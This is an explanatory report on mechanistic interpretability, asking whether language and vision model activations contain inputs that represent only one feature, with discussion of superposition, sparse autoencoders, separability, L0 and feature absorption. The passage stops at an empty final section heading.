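# Whether neural network activations contain pure single-feature examples

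## What counts as a pure single-feature example?

A pure single-feature example is an input for which a neural network represents only one feature, meaning one property of that input. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by examining its internals. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it processes text or images, then try to factorise each record into a sum of a few parts that recur across many inputs. This problem is hard in general and usually has more than one solution. It is far easier if every part occurs alone at least once, because an algorithm can look for those occurrences and build everything else from them. Whether this happens in real networks is an empirical question, but the answer depends on what "alone" means, and the literature uses "purity" in at least two senses.

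### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer holds a list of d numbers, called the activation vector x, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of one). The length d is 768 in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Interpreting the entries of this list, called neurons, one at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to only one feature monosemantic.

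A more promising guess is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space of activation vectors, and that this direction need not line up with any neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The features can still be complicated functions of the input, because only the step from strengths to activation vector is linear.

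Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. When the features were common, a network kept only as many as it had dimensions, in directions at right angles to one another, but when they were rare, it kept more and their directions overlapped. With five features, two dimensions and each feature active 5 percent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

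The pentagon also produces interference, a false signal for features that are absent. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, a readout along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31. The readouts for the two remaining features are about −0.81, and the network's output function, a ReLU, replaces these negative values with zero. A small negative bias reduces the positive interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study a counterpart of interference in a network's weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider it a central issue for explaining a whole model and not just its behaviour on one example.

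Superposition is useful because rare features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by the number of active features in the input. As features grow rarer, the terms for zero and one active feature come to dominate. Pure single-feature examples are therefore part of the standard explanation of why superposition works, but that explanation uses synthetic data in which features activate independently.

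### The activation model

These ideas combine into a short equation:

x = b + Dz + error

The offset b is the same for every input. D is the dictionary, a table with d rows and K columns. Its columns D_1 to D_K are the feature directions, or atoms, each of length 1. The code z lists the strengths of the K features on this input, most of which are zero. The features with non-zero strength form the support of the code, and the number of them is its L0. The error term is the part of the activation left over after the offset and the dictionary's reconstruction are subtracted. Under superposition, K is larger than d.

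Feature strengths in this model cannot be negative. A feature is either absent or present to some degree, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell (2026) calls this restriction a "common but non-essential choice" in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. It is closer to essential for pure examples, because the usual methods of finding them depend on it.

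Nobody knows D or z in advance. Researchers usually estimate both with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder subtracts an offset from x, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which leaves many exact zeros in the code. The decoder multiplies the code by the learned dictionary and adds the offset back. Training penalises both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors and the sum of the strengths, which pushes the code towards few active entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

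A latent is one unit of an SAE's code. It is an estimate of a feature and may not match that feature. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Purity and separability

A pure example of feature i is an input whose code has exactly one non-zero entry, z_i, so that x = b + z_i D_i + error. Separability is the much stronger condition that the data contain at least one pure example of each of the K features.

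The definition refers to the code, but under superposition the activation vector alone may not determine the code. In the pentagon, the two neighbours of direction 1 add up to a vector that points exactly along direction 1. An input with both neighbouring features at strength 1.62 therefore produces the same activation vector as one with only feature 1 at strength 1. The SAE penalty is 1 for the single-feature code and 3.24 for the two-feature code, so an ideal SAE would choose the single-feature code and count the mixed input as pure.

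Separability makes the factorisation problem easier to solve. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, surveys the version in which the dictionary and codes contain no negative numbers. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, and several dictionaries may fit the same data perfectly. If separability holds, there is no error and the analyst has subtracted b, then every data point is a non-negative mixture of atoms, and the data include a scaled copy of each atom. The data therefore lie inside the cone that the atoms span. The analyst can recover the atoms by finding the cone's extreme rays, the edges that no mixture of its other members can produce. This works only if no atom is a mixture of other atoms, a condition that the pentagon breaks. Algorithms can find these rays in polynomial time, and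 some tolerate a limited amount of noise. Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, remark that separability turns estimation into "a searching problem".

Activation vectors often contain negative numbers, but these methods can still apply to them. In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) require only the codes to be non-negative, not the data or atoms. They also place separability at the strong end of a range of conditions, the weaker of which don't require pure examples.

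Dorrell applies separability to SAE-style dictionaries. The result assumes separable data, at least one data point with no active features, and features whose average strength is small compared with their strength when they appear alone. Under these assumptions, a code that gives each feature its own latent meets a necessary condition for an optimal dictionary. The condition is not sufficient, so the result does not show that training would arrive at that code.

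The same assumption arose long ago in other fields, including hyperspectral imaging. There a camera, often on a satellite, records each pixel at 100 to 200 wavelengths, and a pixel that covers 30 percent grass and 70 percent road has a spectrum mixed in those proportions. The pure-pixel assumption states that for each material, some pixel shows only that material. Gillis considers this sensible where the spatial resolution is fairly high, but rejects it for photographs of faces, since no photograph in the collection will show a nose with nothing around it. A token in the middle of a paragraph may well be closer to the face case, since it combines grammar, subject and style.

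Topic models treat a document as a mixture of topics, so a pure example would be a document about a single topic. Gillis reports that researchers find it more reasonable to assume instead that each topic has an anchor word, a word that no other topic uses. This is the same separability assumption with the data table's rows and columns swapped. Chen and colleagues warn that real text easily violates separability because topics are correlated and share keywords.

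### Three grades of purity

An input is exactly pure if its activation vector equals z_i D_i, with no offset and no error, where z_i is the feature's strength and D_i is its direction. Pure examples of one feature lie on a single ray from the origin, and doubling z_i doubles the vector. Any constant component in the layer's activations rules out exact purity.

A more lenient standard lets the analyst subtract a constant background b first, so that the ray starts at b. SAEs include this step. Dorrell shows that when reconstruction is nearly perfect, the best b for an idealised SAE is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all data points. This point may not be the activation vector of an input without features. Subtracting b also removes only what is constant across inputs. A feature that is active on every input with varying strength stays in the code,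 so no input can be a pure example of any other feature.

Approximate purity needs a number. With atoms of unit length, a suitable score for feature i is

z_i² / Σ_j z_j²

which equals 1 only if feature i is the sole active feature. The atoms must have unit length because anyone could otherwise double an atom, halve its strengths and change the score without any change in the network. An input with 50 equally strong features scores 0.02. An input with one feature at strength 10 and fifty others at strength 1 scores 100/150, or 0.67: many weak companions can do as much damage as one strong one.

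The score also ignores overlap between atoms. Suppose the 51 atoms in the last example have an average cosine of 0.022 with one another, the figure that *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports for the large majority of latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Summed over more than a thousand pairs, these small overlaps raise the squared length of Dz from 150 to about 226. The dominant feature's 100 is then 44 percent of the squared length, although the score is still 0.67.

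This kind of score has a precedent in imaging. In *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) measure a pixel's purity by the length of the vector that lists its materials' shares. The shares sum to one, so this length runs from 1/√N for an even mixture of N materials to 1 for a pure pixel. Activation strengths have no fixed sum, so the score above divides by the total of the squares. The purest pixel in an image reveals little about how purity is spread across materials, so Lin and colleagues define a further measure that reaches 1 only when every material has its own pure pixel. Likewise, excellent scores for a few features would fall well short of approximate separability.

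In practice, the code comes from an SAE, and a zero in it doesn't guarantee that the feature is absent. The encoder's ReLU sets weak signals to zero, so an activation can have an estimated score of 1 even when it contains faint features, which end up in the error term. A score of 1 is therefore weak evidence of purity unless the error is also small.

### Purity and selectivity

Purity in this sense is a property of an input. Much of the interpretability literature instead studies whether a latent fires on only one kind of input. This report calls that property selectivity, and a small invented example shows how much it can differ from purity. Rows are features, columns are inputs, and entries are strengths.

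| | "Paris" in a news report | "Paris" in a recipe | "bread" in a news report | "bread" in a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Paris" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "bread" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| News report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A latent that tracked the first row would be perfectly selective for one word, firing whenever "Paris" occurs and never otherwise. But the table contains no pure example of any feature, because every column has more than one non-zero entry. The "Paris" inputs score 4/5 and the "bread" inputs 9/10. A fifth input whose only active feature was "news report", perhaps a bare dateline, would be a pure example of that feature, even though the feature fires on several different words. So a feature can be selective for one word without having a pure example, and vice versa.

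Another difference is that selectivity depends on a set of labels, while purity depends only on a code. The "news report" row, for example, is unselective if the labels are words and perfectly selective if they are genres.

Published measures called "purity" often measure selectivity. Cho and colleagues study latents that fire on a single vocabulary item, and their "lexical purity" is the share of a latent's top twenty activating tokens that are the most frequent token or its variants. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on SAEs for images, defines "class purity" as the fraction of a latent's activating samples that belong to its dominant class. Both measures describe a row of the table. A latent could reach the maximum on either one even if dozens of other latents fired on all the same inputs.

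### Neurons that respond to one feature

The counterpart of an anchor word in a neural network is a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one feature. Row n of the dictionary D lists how much each feature contributes to neuron n, so neuron n is monosemantic if that row has a single non-zero entry. Transposed separability would require such a neuron for every feature.

Under superposition, a layer has more features (K) than neurons (d), so it cannot have a separate monosemantic neuron for every feature. The number of neurons does not limit the number of pure examples in the same way, because each example is an input, and there are usually far more inputs than neurons. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, had 512 neurons and 8 billion activation vectors. The scarcity of monosemantic neurons in language models is therefore not evidence against pure examples. A layer made up entirely of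 monosemantic neurons might also have no pure examples, since several neurons could fire on every input.

The transposed condition hardly makes sense in some layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that where no activation function acts on each coordinate separately, as in word embeddings, one can apply a random invertible linear map to the vectors, undo it in the following weights and get an identical model. The map scrambles every neuron but doesn't change the number of non-zero entries in each code, so a pure example stays pure.

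Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so every activation vector had a single non-zero entry. The neurons could still be polysemantic, because responding to more than one feature can lower the loss. In a model with one on-off neuron, there might be four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. An activation vector with one non-zero entry can therefore be ambiguous between two features, but an analyst who treated neurons as the basic units would call every input in such a model pure.

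### Purity relative to a dictionary

The problem in that last case is general, because which examples are pure depends on the dictionary. An example from Gillis's survey has three neurons and four inputs, with activation vectors (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). If the first three vectors serve as atoms, then three inputs are pure and the fourth is an equal mixture of all three. If the three neurons serve as atoms, no input is pure. Both dictionaries have three atoms, reproduce the data exactly and need no negative strengths.

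The algebra lets an analyst go further and treat every data point as pure. Gillis (2017), in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, notes that any data table equals itself multiplied by the identity matrix. In this factorisation, every data point is its own atom, and every code has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. Separability holds perfectly, but we learn nothing about the network from it. The clustering method k-means is similar because it assigns each data point to one cluster centre, and so treats every input as pure by assumption.

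As SAEs get wider, they tend toward giving each data point its own atom. Suppose two perpendicular atoms reproduce a data point at strengths 3 and 4, so the penalty on the code is 7. A single new atom pointing straight at the data point reproduces it equally well at strength 5, which lowers the penalty to 5 if there are enough atoms to spare one. Dorrell uses this argument to show that a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with one atom per data point, or one per ray if several data points lie on the same ray from b. The early stages of this process are known as feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters) was replaced in larger SAEs by separate latents for its digits, its letters and its ASCII content. A high rate of pure inputs under a very wide SAE may therefore reflect the SAE's width rather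 than the network.

The question is meaningful only if we choose the dictionary of features by some criterion other than purity. Bricken and colleagues list three criteria for a good decomposition that we could use: people can interpret the conditions under which each feature is active, the feature's effects on later layers agree with that interpretation, and the features together account for a good part of what the layer does. None of these concerns how many features are active at once, so a dictionary could meet all three even if every input activated several features.

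These demands rule out some dictionaries but do not determine a single one. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against assuming that an SAE reveals a unique feature basis. Classical theory offers uniqueness if the atoms overlap little, but according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) judges high overlap likely unavoidable in large language models. The choice of dictionary also matters in practice. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs from different families on the same language model by deleting latents for matching tokens, and found that the damage lasted under one family but was quickly repaired under another.

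*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests fine-tuning a language model around a fixed SAE until its activations are sparse combinations of that SAE's atoms, with little overlap among them. Each activation vector then has one code, so whether an input is pure has a definite answer. For an ordinary model, the answer has to specify which dictionary was used, and it is more trustworthy if it stays the same when the SAE's width or family changes.

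## How often can a feature be active with no other?

For a given dictionary, the number of pure examples depends mostly on how many features are active at once, and it falls exponentially as that number grows. Suppose features occur independently. If one other feature is active on a typical input, more than a third of a feature's occurrences are pure. If forty others are active, the feature has to occur more than 10¹⁷ times before an analyst can expect one pure occurrence. Real features are correlated, which can raise or lower these numbers by many orders of magnitude, and some features can never occur alone.

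### Independent features

Let p_j be the fraction of inputs on which feature j is active. An input with feature i active is pure if every other feature is silent. Under independence, the probability of this is

Π (1 − p_j) ≈ e^(−λ)

where the product runs over all features except i, and λ is the sum of their frequencies. This sum is the expected number of other active features. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It is always slightly too generous, and for frequent features the gap is noticeable. With four other features, each active on 40 percent of inputs, the exact chance is 0.13 and the approximation gives 0.20. SAEs can contain such frequent units, known as dense latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

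The last two columns of the table below are for a feature that is active on one token in a million. In a billion tokens, it occurs 1,000 times.

| λ | Chance that an occurrence is pure | Expected pure occurrences in a billion tokens | Tokens needed to expect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 368 | 2.7 million |
| 3 | 0.05 | 50 | 20 million |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 22 billion |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10²³ |
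| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |

More data helps very little. To expect at least one pure occurrence of feature i in N tokens, λ must be below ln(N p_i), which is about 7 for this feature and a billion tokens. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 2.3. Even a feature active on every one of a billion tokens would need λ below 21.

Pure examples remain rare even if a few other features are allowed to be active. When λ is 40, the chance that at most ten other features are active is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. An input with many active features could still be approximately pure if one of them were far stronger than the rest, but this calculation does not account for feature strength.

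### Rare features

A rare feature is as likely as a common one to be alone on any given occurrence, with probability e^(−λ), but it has fewer occurrences. Separability requires a pure example of every feature, so it is most likely to fail on the rarest features. At λ = 10, a feature with 1,000 occurrences has about a 4.4 percent chance of at least one pure example.

Another problem is that an SAE may have no latent for a very rare feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They took between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), estimated how often each concept appeared in the training text, and checked whether each SAE had a latent for it. The chance of finding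 a latent passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens).

The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would be well above that threshold, but would have only about an even chance of having a latent in the smallest SAE. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they could find latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE.

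A concept without its own latent can still affect the code. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The SAE then represents a single rare feature as a mixture, so any pure examples of that feature look impure. Such a concept may also end up in the error term, which can make an input that contains it look purer than it is.

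### How many features are active at once?

An SAE's mean L0 is the natural estimate of λ. It equals the sum of all the latents' activation frequencies, so if features activate independently, it differs from λ only by the frequency of feature i, which is usually tiny.

Published values of L0 vary widely, however, because the people who train SAEs choose them, either by fixing the number of active latents or by adjusting a penalty until the number is close to what they want. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token in each of the three Claude SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models at several levels of sparsity for each location in the network. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), which covers the later Gemma 3 models, uses L0 targets of 10, 50, 100 and 150. The estimated chance of a pure occurrence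 is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at a target of 10 and 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ at a target of 150.

The range can be just as wide within a single layer of the same language model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values between 19 and 626. The mean squared error fell from 3.34 at the lowest L0 to 0.12 at the highest. The chance of a pure occurrence is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ at the lowest L0 and about 10⁻²⁷² at the highest.

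If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were infinitely wide and had one active latent per input, every input would be pure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting" in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an SAE's L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features truly active on an input. They first tested this on synthetic data with known features. One dataset had five features, each active on 40 percent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the correct atoms, but one with an L0 of 1.8 moved away from them, even though it started training with them. Its atoms for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative,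 the component was negative too.

They then built a dataset with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. In an SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary under the same limit on active latents. An analyst who chose between SAEs by reconstruction error at that L0 would therefore discard the one with the true dictionary.

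Their two-feature example shows why. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40 percent, always at strength 1, and the remaining inputs are empty. An SAE that allows only one active latent per input has to treat every non-empty input as pure. If its atoms are correct, it misses feature 2 on all the joint inputs, and its average error is 0.4. Tilting the first atom towards feature 2, with weights of 0.6 on feature 1 and 0.4 on feature 2, reduces the error to 0.15. A low L0 can therefore make inputs look purer while causing the atoms to mix features.

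Because nobody knows the true features of real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. This average rises when many atoms contain a piece of the same feature, because they then point in more similar directions. In the 50-feature dataset, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. The SAEs also did best near that value on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that allowed only a few latents per task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at about 200 to 250, but most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

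This is the best available estimate of λ, but it is imprecise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that the curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an optimum. The estimate also depends on the SAE's width. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent.

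Other evidence points to lower values. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well single latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs identified the first letter of a word. The best results came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but they caution against treating these values as optimal. The disagreement hardly matters for purity. The chance of a pure occurrence is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ at λ = 25 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at λ = 200, so an analyst would expect to find none in a billion tokens in either case.

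L0 could also be a biased estimate of λ at any setting. It is too low if the error term contains features that the SAE missed. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power. The SAE had evidently lost information that GPT-4 uses.

L0 overcounts the active features if some of the active latents are spurious. Templeton and colleagues do not consider very weak activations especially meaningful, and report that setting them to zero need not increase the reconstruction error much. But ignoring weak activations can also remove features that affect the model's answer. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and for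 California were among the five that contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th and 97th by strength across the prompt.

### Counts for individual tokens

How often pure examples occur can depend far more on the low end of the L0 distribution than on its mean, because a mean L0 of 100 still allows some tokens to have only a few active features. Suppose that λ is 3 on one percent of tokens and 100 on the rest, and that feature i is equally likely to occur on any token. About one occurrence in 2,000 is then pure, and almost all of these are on the tokens where λ is 3. Applying the mean λ of 99 to every token would instead give a chance of about 10⁻⁴³.

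Many SAEs can't show whether any tokens have only one active feature. A TopK SAE, the design that Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest latents on every input and sets the others to zero. With k = 32, it gives 32 active latents whether the input contains one feature, none or many. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k, so the surplus latents rarely drop to zero.

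Each latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs has its own threshold, below which it is set to zero, so the number of active latents can vary by token. Lieberum and colleagues report it as a mean. The design used for Gemma 3 also allows the number to vary, but McDougall and colleagues give a training penalty that grows with the square of the difference between an input's number of active latents and a target. With a target of 100, an input with one active latent incurs the same penalty as an input with 199. If pure inputs exist, this penalty pushes the SAE to describe them with more latents than they need.

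Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) give better evidence in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which plots the distribution of active latents per input. Their method fixes the average number of active latents over a batch and lets individual inputs differ. Some inputs had one active latent and others had more than 80. The peak at the low end came from the marker that opens each text. Nothing precedes that marker, so its activation vector is the same every time, and an SAE can represent any constant vector with a single latent. The peak is therefore not direct evidence of pure examples. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that these activations don't contain much information. Lieberum and colleagues leave such markers out of both training and evaluation, so the markers don't affect the L0 values for Gemma Scope.

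### Correlated features

Correlation can raise or lower the chance of purity without changing λ. Suppose there are 100 other features, each active on 10 percent of inputs, so that λ is 10. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are inactive is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose instead that they form ten groups of ten. If the members of a group always occur together, there are effectively ten independent events, and the probability rises to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If the members of a group exclude one another, their frequencies add up to 1, so exactly one member of each group is active on every input and the probability is zero.

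Feature i has more pure examples than e^(−λ) suggests if the other features tend to be inactive when it is active, and fewer if they tend to be active with it. Both patterns are common in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider negative correlations prevalent and give the example of Harry Potter and French poetry, which are unrelated topics. But excluding one unrelated feature out of thousands barely changes λ, while a single feature that is always active with feature i leaves it with no pure examples.

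Features that are active together are easy to find. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents on the last word were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The other four accompany the first because of what the bridge is and what it is called, so an analyst who collected more sentences with the same phrase would find them active there too.

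### Features that imply other features

Some features, by definition, are never active alone. If "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, then no dataset, however large, contains a pure example of "dog". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this a hierarchy, with "animal" as the parent and "dog" as the child. The parent may still have pure examples, such as a sentence about an unspecified animal, but separability fails because the child has none.

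An SAE tends to merge the two features because one atom that points along the sum of "animal" and "dog" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate atoms, which is also why a very wide SAE gives each data point its own atom. The "animal" latent then fires on other animals but not on dogs. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

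Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four synthetic features at right angles to one another, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features were independent, about 68 percent of the occurrences of each rarer feature were pure, and the SAE learned all four features correctly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did, still on 5 percent of inputs, which left it with no pure examples. The SAE learned an atom for the sum of the two features, and the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

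The same thing happens in language models. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent seemed to detect words that start with "S", but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The "starts with S" component in the "short" atom was about a fifth as large as in the general latent's atom, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the atom and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of openly available ones.

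Absorption therefore makes some inputs look pure when they are not. "Short" might activate only one latent, although the model represents both the word and its first letter. An algorithm that looks for extreme rays has the same problem. If the data contain "animal" alone and "animal" plus "dog" in fixed proportions, those two vectors are the extreme rays. The "dog" direction lies outside the data's cone, so the algorithm returns the combined vector instead. If the proportions vary, the data come close to the "dog" direction only where "dog" is much stronger than "animal".

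Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different kind of merging, in which a parent's latent replaces those of its children. In their model, every child's atom is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that is unique to that child. Suppose that k children are active and that each active latent costs c. Coding the children separately costs ck and leaves no error. A single parent latent costs c and leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

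c > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, using the parent latent gives a lower loss above c = 0.5 for two active children and above c = 0.31 for five. It never gives a lower loss for one active child, because a single latent can code that child exactly. With a strong enough penalty, an input about apples, bananas and pears can therefore activate only one latent, for fruit.

Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on simulated data, and the switch came within 15 percent of the predicted value in all 30 settings. The SAEs they trained on such data matched the theory less closely, with the number of active latents within one of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. They also examined how the atoms for related words are arranged in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a real language model. The arrangement fits the theory but doesn't show how often an input with several active children receives a single-latent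 code.

### Features that come in groups

Pure examples are also impossible if every input has one feature from each of several groups. If a network represents only the colour and shape of an object, two features are active on every input, and neither "red" nor "circle" ever occurs alone. With ten such groups, exactly ten features are always active. Words may have this structure, since each has a first letter, a part of speech and a language. If a model represents the first letter of every word, no word can be a pure example of any other feature.

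In this situation, the data don't even determine the feature directions. Adding a vector t to every colour's direction and subtracting t from every shape's direction leaves every sum of a colour and a shape unchanged. No amount of data can distinguish the original dictionary from the shifted one unless some inputs lack a colour or a shape.

Pure examples become possible if the features are redefined as differences from a reference. An analyst can choose the red circle as the reference and put its activation vector into the offset b. A blue circle then has only one active feature, "blue instead of red", and a red square has only "square instead of circle". Statisticians treat categories in the same way when they measure each one against a baseline. With many groups, however, a pure example has to match the baseline in every group except one, and the chance of this falls exponentially with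 the number of groups. Pure examples are therefore usually very improbable, and are likely enough to be useful only if most groups have one value that occurs nearly all the time, such as "absent". This is the ordinary sparse model, in which a feature is usually inactive.

### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a more general version of the group structure for DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. The model divides an image into small patches and computes an activation vector for each one. Fel and colleagues suggest that each vector is a sum of several mixtures, and that each mixture combines a few reference points, or archetypes, from one group. A patch might be a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. In symbols,

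x = Σ_g Σ_a w_ga A_ga

where A_ga is archetype a of group g. The weights w_ga are non-negative and add up to 1 within each group. A patch can therefore be halfway between brown and grey, which the simpler colour-and-shape model does not allow, but it can't have no colour at all.

The mixtures of one group's archetypes fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are archetypes. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of these polytopes, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a bounded region near an archetype, whereas in the model x = b + Dz + error it is a direction with no limit on its strength.

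Part of the argument for the hypothesis comes from DINOv2's architecture, which uses attention to move information between patches. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the network adds up the results from all the heads. This is a sum of mixtures, as the hypothesis requires. But the vectors that a head averages depend on the image, while archetypes are supposed to be the same for all images. So the architecture makes the hypothesis natural but doesn't imply that a fixed set of archetypes exists.

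The rest of the evidence comes from an SAE with 32,000 atoms and an average of eight active latents per patch, which explained over 88 percent of the variance in DINOv2's activations. Fel and colleagues found that the atoms became more similar during training than they would be if features were sparse and nearly independent, which should make the atoms close to perpendicular. The atoms were also concentrated in relatively few dimensions, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions and represented opposite ends of one scale. The activation vectors from a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed the information about each patch's position.

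These findings are evidence against a dictionary of nearly independent directions, but weaker evidence for Minkowski sums. Hierarchies and other correlations between features could also produce similar atoms, and any property that varies smoothly across an image should produce a connected set of activations. The SAE's design may also contribute to the overlap, because it required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, and such averages share whatever most activations have in common. Fel and colleagues present the hypothesis as a refined view to explore.

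If the hypothesis is correct, looking for extreme points in the data will not find the archetypes. A corner of a polytope is the point that lies furthest in some direction. In a sum of polytopes, that point is the sum of the furthest points of each polytope, so every corner is the sum of one archetype from each group. For example, let colours range from red at (1, 0) to blue at (3, 0), and shapes from circle at (0, 1) to square at (0, 2). The possible activations fill a rectangle whose corners are the red circle at (1, 1), the blue circle at (3, 1), the red square at (1, 2) and the blue square at (3, 2), none of which is an archetype.

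There can also be far more corners than archetypes. Three groups of ten archetypes have 30 archetypes in total but up to 1,000 corners, so an algorithm that treated each corner as a feature could report over thirty times too many. A single archetype can be a corner only if zero is a corner of every other group, so that those groups can contribute nothing. If the groups were animals, colours and textures, an animal archetype could be a corner only if there were patches with no colour and no texture.

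## What is present in almost every activation?

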